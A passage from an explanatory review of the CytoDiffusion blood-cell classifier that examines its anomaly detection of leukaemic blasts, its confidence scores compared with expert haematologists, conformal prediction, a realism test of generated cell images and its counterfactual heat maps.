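In *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology*, Chatterjee, Sivakumar and Mukhopadhyay (2026) tested diffusion detectors on blood and bone marrow cells. They trained the detectors on normal cells without dividing them into types. To score a cell, they added some noise to its image, had the model remove the noise and measured how much the result differed from the original. The model should make an abnormal cell look more normal, so the result should differ more from the original than it would for a normal cell.

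For the blood test, they trained on 10,383 mature white cells and tested on 4,450 mature cells and 3,532 others, mostly immature cells from a collection on acute myeloid leukaemia. Their best model, which treats rotated and mirrored cells alike, had an AUC of 0.720. Of the 400 cells it ranked most suspicious, 325 were abnormal, compared with about 177 expected by chance. On bone marrow, with one type of lymphocyte as the normal class, the best AUC was 0.684.

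These figures are far below CytoDiffusion's 0.982. Learning from labelled cell types and starting from Stable Diffusion may have helped CytoDiffusion. Bodzas may also be an easier collection, because its six familiar classes don't include immature granulocytes, some of which are easily mistaken for blasts. The possible patient overlap and staining differences described earlier could also have made the blasts easier to separate from the familiar cells. Testing CytoDiffusion on the images Chatterjee and colleagues used would help distinguish between these explanations.

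### What the rates mean for 200 cells

Blasts made up 70% of the Bodzas test set, but most smears have few or none. The table applies the test's sensitivity and specificity to a standard count of 200 white cells.

| Blasts among 200 cells | Blasts flagged | Other cells flagged | Share of flags that are blasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.6 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 19% |
| 40 | 36.2 | 6.1 | 86% |

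If two of 200 cells on a smear were blasts, for example, the system would flag an average of 1.8 blasts (0.905 × 2) and 7.5 other cells (0.038 × 198). For half the flagged cells on such a smear to be blasts, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% with no loss of sensitivity.

One flagged cell isn't enough to call a smear suspicious. If errors were independent, more than 99.9% of smears without blasts would have at least one flag. Counting flags helps only when there are many blasts. A smear without blasts would have 7.6 flags on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Two blasts would raise the average to 9.3, which is well within the normal variation, and forty would raise it to about 42.

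The system could still save a haematologist time by passing on only the flagged cells. On the smear with two blasts, the haematologist would look at about nine cells instead of 200. At least one of the blasts would be among them 99% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

That assumption is optimistic, because a patient's blasts tend to look alike. The system could miss nearly all the blasts in a patient whose blasts closely resemble lymphocytes, catch every one in another patient, and still have an average sensitivity of 90.5%.

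The table also assumes that the rates hold in another laboratory with the same cut-off, and that the system accepts the other cells as readily as it accepted the familiar cells in the Bodzas test. If neutrophils rarely trigger a flag and monocytes often do, a smear with many monocytes will produce more false flags than the table shows. Real smears also contain artefacts and cells outside the six Bodzas classes, such as immature granulocytes. The system might flag many of these, and some of those flags would be useful even though the cells aren't blasts.

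### Why a laboratory would train on blasts

Blasts are a well-known cell type, and a laboratory looking for leukaemia would include them in its training images, as the Cambridge-led team did with CytoData. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Inference Pipeline for Robust White Blood Cell Classification* (Dai, Ng and Chen, 2026) describes finding blasts and other critical rare types as a focus of the WBCBench competition, whose entrants also trained their models on labelled blasts.

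CytoDiffusion detected blasts more accurately when its training set included them. In the ordinary accuracy test on Bodzas, for which it had trained on blasts, it misclassified about 11 of 3,200 images. About 1,000 of the 3,200 were blasts. Even if all the mistakes had been missed blasts, it would have recognised about 99% of blasts, compared with 90.5% when it trained without them. If all the mistakes had been other cell types classified as blasts, the false alarm rate would have been 0.5%, compared with 3.8%. The gap would probably shrink on new patients, because the Bodzas training and test sets probably share patients.

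Blasts can be hard to find even for models trained on them. Muminov and Pham's CytoDINO, a classifier for bone marrow, found 85.8% of 2,394 blasts, and 88.2% of the cells it labelled as blasts were blasts. Its sensitivity was lower than CytoDiffusion's for blasts withheld from training, but CytoDINO had to distinguish blasts from 20 other classes, including cells at the next stages of development. Tian and colleagues report that blasts and rare cells remained difficult for WBCBench entrants when the images were heavily degraded.

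Withholding blasts is still a reasonable way to imitate a gap in the training data, because no collection covers every abnormal cell. CytoDINO's test set had only nine cells of a type that points to acute promyelocytic leukaemia, and the model recognised seven. A detector that needs no examples of such cells could catch them when a classifier has no suitable class for them. Blasts are a convenient stand-in because thousands of labelled images are available, enough to measure the miss rate precisely.

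Only two cell types were withheld from training, blasts and erythroblasts, and experts could already recognise both. A new abnormality might be a subtle variant of a known cell, and such variants are the most likely to get a high normality score. The withheld cells also came from the same collection as the training images. Deltadahl and colleagues tested new equipment and unseen cell types separately, so their experiments don't show how many ordinary cells the system would flag after a change of microscope, or whether it would still flag unfamiliar ones.

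A sensible design would train the model on blasts and use the normality score to look for anything else. The CytoData experiment comes closest, because its training classes included blasts and artefacts and the model had to flag erythroblasts. Repeating it with each class withheld in turn would show which kinds of unfamiliar cell the score tends to miss.

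## Comparing the model's confidence with that of experts

CytoDiffusion can be unsure even about a cell of a type it trained on, such as a monocyte that resembles a blast. A flag for unfamiliar cells doesn't cover these cases, so the system also has a confidence score. The boldest claim about the system concerns this score. Parashkev Nachev of University College London, one of the senior authors, says in the University of Cambridge's account that when it comes to recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, "machines may be better at it than we are".

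Deltadahl and colleagues compute the score by taking the gap between the two smallest class errors and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a cell's two smallest errors are 0.80 and 1.05, a gap of 0.25. If the gaps in a set of images range from 0 to 0.30, the cell's confidence score is 0.83. A cell in the same set with errors of 0.95 and 0.98 scores 0.10. The score is not a probability, so 0.83 doesn't mean the answer has an 83% chance of being right.

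### Uncertainty in the image and in the observer

An answer can be uncertain for two reasons. The image may not contain enough information to identify the cell type, because it is blurred or the cell is halfway between two stages of development. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and no observer can remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the observer. For example, a trainee who has seen few blasts may hesitate over a cell that a specialist would recognise at once.

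A more experienced reader or more training data will help when the uncertainty comes from the observer, but when it comes from the image, the laboratory needs a better image, more cells or a different test.

Deltadahl and colleagues want to know how much of CytoDiffusion's uncertainty is of each kind. They can't measure this directly, because nobody knows how much information an image contains. So they use psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus.

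### The psychometric function

In a typical psychophysical experiment, a volunteer tries to detect a faint tone. At very low volume the volunteer is guessing. As the volume rises, the share of correct answers climbs along an S-shaped curve, the psychometric function, and levels off just below 100%, because people sometimes press the wrong button. In its standard form, the function is:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · S(x; m, w)

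Here x is the strength of the signal, ψ(x) is the share of correct answers, and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other four symbols describe the observer:

- γ is the guess rate, the accuracy when there is no usable signal. The team fixed it at 1/10 because there are ten classes.
- λ is the lapse rate, the share of errors that remain when the signal is as strong as possible.
- m is the threshold, which sets where along the horizontal axis the curve rises.
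- w is the width, the range of signal strengths over which most of the rise takes place.

With a guess rate of 10% and a lapse rate of 2%, accuracy is 10% when S is 0, 54% when S is 0.5 and 98% when S is 1. The formula in the preprint swaps γ and λ. With the same numbers, accuracy would range from 2% to 90%, so even a flawless observer could not exceed 90%. This is probably a printing error, because the team fitted the curves with psignifit, an existing package for this kind of analysis.

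A psychometric function relates an observer's accuracy to signal strength. Signal strength can't be adjusted directly in blood cell images, so the team used confidence instead. The team argues that an ideal observer adds no uncertainty of its own, so the observer's confidence depends only on how clearly the image shows the cell type. Accuracy plotted against confidence should then follow a psychometric function, and the team reasons that the closer an observer comes to such a curve, the closer it is to the ideal.

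### What the team found

For the published analysis, Deltadahl and colleagues grouped the 1,000 CytoData test images by confidence score, calculated CytoDiffusion's accuracy in each group and fitted the curve to the results. They report an excellent fit, with little uncertainty about the threshold and width, and conclude that most of the model's uncertainty comes from the images.

They then fitted curves for the six human experts, scoring each expert against the experts' consensus. According to the preprint, these curves use the 200 images that all six labelled. The team drew each expert's curve twice, once with CytoDiffusion's confidence on the horizontal axis and once with the experts' confidence. To calculate the experts' confidence in an image, they counted "high" as 1, "moderate" as 2/3, "low" as 1/3 and "none" as 0, then averaged over everyone who had labelled it.

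CytoDiffusion's confidence predicted better than the experts' average confidence when an expert would disagree with the consensus. The model's score gave the better fit for Expert 5, whom the article presents as representative, and it separated the six experts' thresholds and widths more clearly than their own ratings did.

The team also drew a curve for the discriminative model ViT-B/16, using the gap between its two highest raw class scores as its confidence. The overall fit was good, but at high confidence the accuracy went up and down instead of rising steadily. This is a weakness in a system meant to handle the confident cases on its own. A common fix, dividing all the raw scores by a constant, would not help, because it leaves the images in the same order of confidence.

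The size of the problem is harder to judge, because a few errors in small groups of images may have caused an uneven stretch of the curve. The team left EfficientNetV2-M out of this comparison, as it did in the test on unfamiliar cells.

### Does a good fit mean near-ideal uncertainty?

An ideal observer's accuracy should follow an S-shaped curve, but a mediocre observer's can too. For example, in a simple task with two equally common cell types, each observer might see the signal plus random noise. The ideal observer would have only the noise in the image, while a less skilled one would have twice as much.

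| Signal strength | Ideal observer's accuracy | Less skilled observer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 93% |

The two sets of numbers follow the same curve, but the second is twice as wide. If each observer's confidence rose in step with the signal, both would show an excellent fit, and you could not tell from the fit that the second observer was adding noise. For example, the ViT's curve also fitted well overall, although the model made about 50% more errors than CytoDiffusion.

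The low end of the curve is also a problem, because a confidence of 0 means that two classes are tied. If one of them is usually right, accuracy there should be closer to 50% than to the 10% the team assumed. The curve can still fit because the method allows the threshold to lie outside the range of the data, so only the upper part of the S has to match. The fit also depends on the scale of the confidence scores. Taking their square roots would keep the images in the same order but change the shape of the curve.

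A good fit also doesn't show that the model is calibrated. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so when it gives a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. To test this, the team would first need to convert CytoDiffusion's score into probabilities, using labelled images set aside for that purpose. They could convert it with the fitted curve, but would then have to check the resulting probabilities on new images.

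Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, report the usual calibration check on the Bodzas images. They trained three small discriminative networks, averaged their answers, and sorted the results into 15 bands by predicted probability. They then compared the average probability in each band with the accuracy. The average difference, called the expected calibration error, was 2.3 percentage points. It fell to 0.8 after they divided the raw class scores by a constant fitted on separate images. The main text of the CytoDiffusion article does not report an expected calibration error.

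The same study also measures part of the observer's uncertainty by comparing several networks. Suppose that two networks each give a cell a 50% chance of being a neutrophil and a 50% chance of being a monocyte. Both results indicate that the image is ambiguous. If instead one network gives a 100% chance of a neutrophil and the other a 100% chance of a monocyte, the average is still 50% for each, but the uncertainty comes from the networks, because at least one of them is wrong.

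The Cambridge-led team could apply this test to CytoDiffusion by training several copies. If the copies disagreed on many of the 106 images that the published model got wrong, much of its uncertainty would come from the model itself. If they agreed, that would be weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion, because copies trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes.

### Was the comparison with experts fair?

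The experts chose from only four levels of confidence, while the model's score can take any value between 0 and 1. Averaging six ratings allows up to 19 values, but the experts mostly chose "high". In the preprint's pairwise comparisons of the ratings, both experts chose "high" in 2,556 cases. The preprint gives the total number of comparisons as 3,000 in one place and as 6,000 (30 for each of 200 images) in another, so the share is either 85% or 43%.

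Ratings bunched like this make a poor horizontal axis. The team divided the 200 images into 12 groups. If the images were evenly spread, each group had about 17, and one answer would change a group's accuracy by about six percentage points. With most ratings at the top of the scale, the lowest groups would have contained very few images. Part of the model's advantage may therefore come from its finer scale.

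Averaging also changes what the ratings measure. Expert 5's own ratings can show whether that expert knows when they are likely to be wrong, but the average over six people measures how difficult the group found the image. An expert who is unusually weak at, say, telling monocytes from blasts might be well aware of the weakness, but the average might not show that awareness.

The experts' majority vote also determined the correct answers. Each expert's own vote counted toward that majority, which raises the expert's score. The most experienced expert broke ties and so was automatically right in those cases. An expert who correctly identified a blast that the other five took for a lymphocyte would be marked wrong, and high confidence in that answer would look like poor judgment of their own accuracy.

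Some of these objections have good answers. Averaging six opinions usually gives a better estimate of difficulty than using one, so in that respect the comparison favours the humans. The 200 shared images were not part of the label review described earlier, so the model did not influence their labels. Most importantly, the experts never saw CytoDiffusion's confidence scores, yet those scores predicted where individual experts would depart from the consensus. This is hard to explain unless the scores reflect something about the images that makes them difficult for people too.

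The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that CytoDiffusion's confidence is a useful measure of how difficult an image is, and perhaps a better one than a coarse four-level rating. In a fairer comparison, each expert would give their confidence as a percentage, which would be tested on how well it predicts that expert's errors. The correct answers would come from the other five experts or, better, from a test such as flow cytometry.

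### Was the model "slightly better than humans"?

Deltadahl's remark about accuracy in the University of Cambridge's account is hard to check because the article's main text gives no accuracy figure for the experts.

The preprint's label review allows a rough comparison of accuracy. When a version of CytoDiffusion disagreed with the original expert, the reviewers overturned the expert's label 407 times and upheld it 409 times. The model was wrong in those 409 cases, and also in any of the 407 where the reviewers chose a third label. When the model and the expert agreed, they shared any mistake, so those cases don't affect the comparison. By this count, the model was at best about as accurate as the experts.

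The result does not rule out a small advantage for either side, because the reviewers could be wrong and the model was not the published one.

The team could run a cleaner test on the 200 shared images by comparing each expert in turn, along with the model, against the majority view of the other five experts. Even then, an accuracy of 90% on 200 images has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a slight advantage could easily be due to chance.

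### Is it ever certain and wrong?

Deltadahl also said that CytoDiffusion "would never say it was certain and then be wrong". This holds for the CytoData test images only if the model's confidence in all 106 of its errors was below the level that counts as certain. The article doesn't define that level, and its main text doesn't report how many errors fall in the highest confidence range.

The lapse rate is the parameter of the psychometric function that bears most directly on the claim, because it describes the errors that remain at maximum confidence. Deltadahl and colleagues estimated it but report only the threshold and the width. Even with an excellent fit, a lapse rate of 1% would mean that the model is sometimes certain and wrong.

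The label review may also hide some of these errors. If the review model confidently agreed with a wrong label, the label stayed, and the same answer from the published model counts as correct.

The clearest reason for doubt comes from cell types the model had not seen in training. In the test of the normality score, the model treated about 480 withheld blasts as familiar cells, although it had no correct class for them.

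Even a test with no confident errors could not establish that such errors never happen. If the true error rate among confident answers is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record.

| Confident answers, all correct | Error rate that can't be ruled out |
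|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If half of the model's answers on the 1,000 test images counted as confident and all 500 were right, the true error rate for confident answers could still be as high as 0.6%. With 200 cells from each of the 4,531 smears reviewed in Florence, and confident answers for half of those cells, that rate would produce about 2,700 confident mistakes. To show that fewer than one confident answer in 10,000 is wrong, the team would need about 30,000 confident answers without a mistake, and more if many of the cells came from the same patients.

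The claim may also not hold for images from other sources. The confidence test used only CytoData. As described earlier, other blood cell classifiers became badly overconfident on images from new laboratories. Mehmood and colleagues found that their networks were very rarely both confident and wrong. When they were, the image was often unlike the training images, for example because it showed two overlapping cells.

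### Sorting cells by confidence

The score could still be useful for the triage that Deltadahl and colleagues propose if most of the errors fall among the low-confidence cells. Letting a model answer only when it is confident enough is called selective prediction, an idea that *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces back to 1957.

Here is an invented distribution of CytoDiffusion's 106 errors:

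| Confidence | Images | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250 | 6 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 15 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 28 |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 100 | 55 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the system would process 800 cells with 23 errors (2.9%) and pass on the other 200, including 83 it had misclassified. With a cut-off of 0.6, it would process 650 cells with eight errors (1.2%) and pass on 350.

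Whether the stricter cut-off is safer depends on how well people classify the cells they receive. The team found that experts depart from the consensus more often when CytoDiffusion's confidence is low. If experts get 20% of the 200 least certain cells wrong, they make 40 errors. With a cut-off of 0.4, the total would then be 63 errors (23 by the system and 40 by people), compared with 106 for the system alone. If the experts also get 10% of the next 150 cells wrong, they make 15 errors there, the same number as the model. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 would then give them 150 more cells to classify without reducing the total number of errors.

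The overall error rate can be low even when the error rate for the most important cells is high. Suppose 40 of the 800 automatically processed cells are blasts and the system classifies ten of them as lymphocytes. The overall error rate is still 2.9%, but the system has missed a quarter of the blasts it handled alone. A laboratory could require a person to check every cell for which "blast" is one of the two most likely classes, however confident the system is.

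The error rate at a given cut-off also depends on the mix of cells, so a cut-off that gives 2.9% errors on CytoData may give a different rate on ordinary blood, where neutrophils are far more common. Deltadahl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could watch the distribution of confidence scores for signs of a faulty microscope or a changed stain. This would take little effort, but an unusual group of patients could shift the scores in the same way.

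Automatic processing would be a large change. CellaVision machines currently suggest a class for each cell and a specialist reviews the images, according to *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory*. One study it covers found that the suggestions were right for 96% of neutrophils but only 62% of basophils. *The Diagnostic Performance of the Cellavision DC-1 Digital Morphology Analyser* states that international standards require a laboratory scientist to verify all medical results. A laboratory that let CytoDiffusion classify cells without review when the model was confident would have to show that its checks still met those standards.

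### Methods that guarantee an error rate

A cut-off chosen by looking at past errors comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by giving a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. The simplest version works with any classifier that produces probabilities:

1. Take labelled images that the model has not trained on. For each one, subtract the probability of the correct class from 1.
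2. Sort the results from smallest to largest. With 99 images and a target of 90%, take the 90th. Suppose that it is 0.85.
3. For a new cell, list every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

A cell with a 97% probability of being a neutrophil gets the set {neutrophil}. A cell with probabilities of 60% for lymphocyte, 30% for blast and 10% for monocyte gets {lymphocyte, blast}, and the laboratory sends it to a person. If new cells come from the same population as the 99 labelled ones, the set will contain the correct class at least 90% of the time on average. CytoDiffusion doesn't produce probabilities, but the method also works with other scores, such as the amount by which a class's error exceeds the smallest error.

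The guarantee applies to all cells together, not specifically to those with a single answer. For 1,000 cells, a 90% target allows 100 sets that omit the correct class. If 800 cells get a single answer that is accepted automatically, and all 100 errors are among them, 12.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. Variants of the method can limit the error rate among accepted answers, at least when there are only two classes.

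Mehmood and colleagues tried conformal prediction on blood cells, using the nine classes of the Bodzas collection. Their networks were about 99% accurate. They set the thresholds on 1,282 images and tested them on 3,205.

| Target | Sets containing the correct class |
|---|---|
| 95% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 89.7% |
| 80% | 79.7% |

All three results fall slightly short of the target, as Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge. The networks are right 99% of the time, yet their sets miss the correct class much more often, probably because many sets are empty. With this version of the method, any set that isn't empty includes the model's best guess, which is nearly always right. At the 80% target, about 19% of the sets must therefore have been empty, meaning that no class was probable enough to list. A laboratory could review every cell with an empty set, but the model would have classified many of those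 cells correctly.

Mehmood and colleagues may have split their images at random rather than by patient. They write that no patient appeared in more than one subset, which would make their test stricter than CytoDiffusion's on the same collection. But the public files don't identify patients, and the subsets match the intended 80%, 20%, 70% and 10% shares to the nearest image, which would rarely happen if each patient's images were kept together. The small shortfalls are also about what chance would produce with a random split. If the split was random, the results are weak evidence of how well the model would work on new patients.

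The guarantee is less useful in practice when few labelled images are available to set the threshold. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) tested this on images of nine types of colon tissue by measuring coverage, the share of new images whose prediction set contains the correct class. When the researchers set the threshold with ten images, coverage was below 85% for 19% of the ten-image samples. With 200 images, the problem disappeared. A laboratory that wanted a separate guarantee for blasts would need a similar number of labelled blasts.

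It would need that separate guarantee because the ordinary one holds only on average. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) confirmed that the ordinary guarantee held on average for skin lesions and tissue slides. The researchers also measured coverage for each type of lesion and for slides from a different source, because the guarantee doesn't extend to either.

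For leukaemia, the most useful guarantee would limit the share of cancers missed. In *Error Reduction in Leukemia Machine Learning Classification With Conformal Prediction*, Lysenkova Wiklander, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) set out to control this false-negative rate when identifying subtypes of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Their classifiers used gene activity instead of images, but the same approach could limit the share of blasts missed.

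Conformal sets can also be compared with the different labels that experts give the same image. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) did this with 438 images from cervical smears, each labelled by four experts. If two experts call a cell mildly abnormal and two call it severely abnormal, a good set should contain both classes and no others. The sets often left out a class that an expert had chosen or included one that no expert had. The usual check, which tests only whether the set contains the consensus label, made the methods look better than they were.

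The 200 shared CytoData images have six labels each, so they could be used to run the same test on CytoDiffusion. If the model's uncertainty comes from the images, the two classes with the smallest errors should be the ones the experts were divided between.

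## Generated cells and heat maps as evidence of what the model learned

The confidence and normality scores are useful only if the model has learned what each cell type looks like. Deltadahl and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of this by asking haematologists to distinguish real cell images from ones the model generated, and by making heat maps of the differences the model finds between cell types.

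### The authenticity test

Ten haematology specialists from the research group, with one to 34 years of experience in blood microscopy, each judged 288 images. Deltadahl and colleagues told them that half the images were real and half synthetic. The specialists decided whether each image was real and which of nine cell types it showed.

The specialists correctly judged whether an image was real or synthetic 52.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 54.2%), with a sensitivity of 55.8% and a specificity of 48.9%. If synthetic images count as the positive class, the specialists labelled 55.8% of the synthetic images and 51.1% of the real ones as synthetic.

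The press release, as reprinted by Healthcare in Europe, says the experts were "no better than chance". Taken at face value, the interval contradicts this because it excludes 50%, but the advantage is tiny. An average specialist got about 151 of 288 images right, compared with 144 expected from guessing. The article's results section calls the images "almost indistinguishable" from real ones, which fits the numbers better.

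Even the small advantage is uncertain. The interval is this narrow only if the 2,880 judgements are independent, but the ten specialists appear to have judged the same 288 images, so several may have noticed the same flaw in a synthetic cell, such as an odd nucleus. If the correlation between any two specialists' results on the same image were 0.1, the 2,880 judgements would carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. The interval would then widen to between 49.8% and 54.8%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

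The average also doesn't rule out that one specialist can recognize the generated cells. If nine of the ten were guessing and the tenth got 73% right, the overall accuracy would still be 52.3%. The article's main text doesn't give individual scores.

Researchers call this kind of experiment a visual Turing test, and according to *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) they have mostly used it on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. GANs could already pass it by 2018. In *Generating Highly Realistic Images of Skin Lesions with GANs*, published that year, three dermatologists and five deep-learning experts judged 30 synthetic and 50 real images with just over 50% accuracy. However, *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models for 3D medical image generation* notes that GANs often suffer from mode collapse, which means they produce only a few of the forms in their training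 data. It found that a diffusion model covered the variety of medical images better. A visual Turing test can't reveal this difference because the judges see one image at a time.

### What realistic images leave open

According to the preprint of *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology*, the team generated the cells with a separate version of the model, not with the classifiers from the accuracy tests. They trained this version on larger images, 512 × 512 pixels, from the public PBC and Bodzas collections, and altered the images only by flipping them. The classifiers also trained on images with shifted colours and on blends of two cells, so the cells they generate might look less natural. The test therefore shows what the method can learn, but it doesn't directly test the models behind the other results.

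#### Typical cells and rare forms

The specialists identified 98.6% of the synthetic images as the intended cell type, with about 20 mismatches in 1,440 judgements, so the generator clearly responds to its class labels.

Experts often agree much less on real cells, as with the Vanderbilt blast images described earlier. The difference may arise because PBC and Bodzas contain mostly clear examples, or because the generator produces cells that are more typical than real ones. The specialists also classified the 144 real images, so the team could distinguish between these explanations by reporting how often those answers matched the labels.

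The way the team generated the images makes the second explanation plausible. They used guidance, in which the model estimates the noise with and without the class label and then exaggerates the difference. The preprint gives a guidance scale of 5, which exaggerates it roughly fivefold. Guidance favours images that clearly belong to their class, but according to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), it also suppresses rarer forms and makes the results less varied. In a simple two-class example in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025), guidance removed outliers but crowded the samples into the centre of the data.

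An unusual blast may be the cell a haematologist most needs to see, but the test had too few images to show whether the generator can make such outliers. If the 144 synthetic images were spread evenly over nine cell types, there were 16 of each. Even with a perfect generator, a set of 16 blasts would have about an 85% chance of missing a form found in 1% of blasts. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), by comparison, uses 10,000 images for each condition and guidance strength in its image experiments, which include Stable Diffusion 1.5.

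A synthetic image can also look convincing because it is cleaner than a real one. In *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025), a pathologist tried to tell 20 real images of lymph nodes from 20 synthetic ones and got 45% right. The synthetic images received higher average quality scores, and the researchers note that their model tends to produce more consistent staining and fewer artefacts than real slides have.

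A measure that compares whole sets of images would better assess variety. Carreras Boada and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance to evaluate the synthetic blood cells from their CytoDiff system. It compares the statistics of image features in the real and synthetic sets, so the score gets worse if the synthetic cells are too alike. The score could still be good if a very rare form were missing, because a few cells barely change the statistics of a large set.

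#### Copies of training images

A generator that only reproduced its training images would get a perfect result in the authenticity test, because experts could do no better than guess which images were real, but it would have learned much less about blood cells than its output suggests.

Such copying is common in some medical image generators. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained a latent diffusion model, the same general type as Stable Diffusion, on 10,000 chest X-rays and had it generate 10,000 more. They used a separate network to match each training image with the most similar synthetic one, even if it was rotated or flipped. They set the threshold for a copy by comparing the training images with real X-rays the generator had never seen, and choosing a similarity level that only 5% of the training images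 exceeded. By this standard, the generator had copied 32.6% of its training images, and 54.5% of the synthetic images were copies.

The rate of copying for blood cells could be quite different. The CytoDiffusion generator had about three times as many training images, and Dar and colleagues found that larger training sets reduced copying. It also started from a model already trained on general pictures. But Dar and colleagues also found that altering the training images in varied ways reduced copying, and the Cambridge-led team used only flips. At the team's usual batch size of ten, the generator was trained on each image about 13 times.

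High-quality generated images can still be copies of patient images. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites evidence that other kinds of generator also copy patient images, but that the lower quality of their output makes the copies harder to recognise.

The team could use the same method to search for copies, with the 1,400 real images it kept out of training as the comparison. The article's main text reports no such search. Copying would weaken the claim that the generator learned the full range of cell shapes, though it would be a smaller privacy problem than with X-rays because both collections are already public.

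#### Shortcuts

The test can't establish that CytoDiffusion learns "the distribution of morphological features rather than artefactual shortcuts", although the article presents it as evidence of this. All the blasts in the generator's training data came from the Bodzas collection, which used manual staining and its own microscope. To pass as real, a synthetic blast needs that stain and background as well as the right nucleus. A model that recognised blasts mainly by the stain could therefore produce equally convincing images. The tests on new equipment, described earlier, are better evidence of whether the model relies on shortcuts.

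### How the heat maps work

CytoDiffusion's counterfactual heat maps are meant to show which parts of a cell would have to change for the model to put it in a different class. They use the noise-prediction errors from classification, but without squaring them, so each position in the compressed image keeps a positive or negative sign. Deltadahl and colleagues compute a map in three steps:

1. For each class c, average the error at every position over N rounds: Δ(c) = (1/N) · Σ (ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)).
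2. Subtract the average error for the predicted class ĉ: δ(c) = Δ(c) − Δ(ĉ).
3. Convert the result into a picture with Stable Diffusion's decoder: H(c) = D(δ(c)).

The noise ε is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the second step, leaving the average difference between the two noise estimates. Each noise estimate implies an estimate of the clean image, so the map shows where the model's reconstruction of the cell changes when the label changes from ĉ to c.

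In the article's main example, the cell is an eosinophil and the alternative is a neutrophil. The heat map highlights the granules, whose size and colour distinguish the two types. When the cell is a neutrophil and the alternative is an eosinophil, the map highlights areas of the cytoplasm where granules would have to appear, but mostly not the shape of the nucleus.

The heat map comparing a monocyte with an immature granulocyte shows subtler differences. It highlights the cytoplasm, which is greyish-blue in monocytes and pinker in immature granulocytes. Dark spots over the monocyte's vacuoles, the small clear bubbles in its cytoplasm, suggest that these would have to be filled in for the cell to be classified as an immature granulocyte. Haematologists use the same features to tell these cells apart.

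These examples are encouraging but few. The article's main figure shows heat maps for every pair of the eight cell types in PBC, based on one cell of each type. PBC has no blasts, so the figure doesn't show what separates a blast from a lymphocyte or monocyte, the distinction that would matter most in a search for leukaemia.

### Do the maps explain the decision?

The authors favor CytoDiffusion's heat maps because they come directly from the model. The maps use the same noise estimates as the classification itself, whereas common methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME explain a discriminative model's decision after the fact. In the authors' view, using the same estimates preserves "the integrity of the decision-making rationale". Physics World described such transparency as essential for clinical use.

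The heat map has the advantage of using the same noise estimates as the decision, but it averages signed errors, whereas the decision compares squared ones. An invented example with two grid positions and two rounds shows how the map and the decision can diverge.

| Position and round | Eosinophil error | Neutrophil error | Difference (map) | Difference of squares (decision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
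| A, round 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| A, round 2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.24 |
| A, average | | | 0 | 0.24 |
| B, round 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, round 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, average | | | 0.4 | 0 |

Position A favours "eosinophil" in both rounds, but the differences cancel out, so it doesn't appear on the map. Position B appears strongly on the map but has no effect on the decision, because both classes fit equally well there.

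These are extreme cases, and real maps may match the decision much better. The team could check by also mapping the differences between squared errors, weighting each noise level as in classification. Those values would add up exactly to the gap that decides between the two classes. The signed map would still be useful for showing the direction of the change.

The colours in the heat maps also need careful interpretation. The decoder was trained to decode compressed pictures, but here it receives the difference between two noise estimates. The article describes strong departures from the background colour as large differences between the classes, but gives no scale relating colour to the size of the effect on the decision.

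A map is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. A direct test would be to alter the highlighted parts of an image, then equally large parts that the map leaves blank, and compare how the answer changes. The article reports no such test. It also doesn't report whether the maps can expose a known shortcut, which the team could test by adding a small mark to every eosinophil in a training set. A shortcut based on the stain would be harder to detect, because the stain colours the cell itself, so a map that highlights the cytoplasm can't show whether the model is responding to the cell's biology or to the stain.

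Favero and colleagues use a different approach that is easier to test. Their diffusion classifier adds noise to a medical image and then generates a complete new version under the other label. In one example, a melanoma changes colour and intensity to become a healthy-looking lesion. A researcher can give the new image back to a classifier and check whether the classification changes. But Favero and colleagues show only examples, so their explanations also lack a systematic test.

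*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that a convincing heat map may not reflect a model's decision process and can mislead clinicians. The study compared seven ways of highlighting the regions behind a model's decisions on breast MRI scans. Two methods consistently did best at explaining a particular class, but which of them came first depended on how the researchers ran the test.

### Do such explanations help clinicians?

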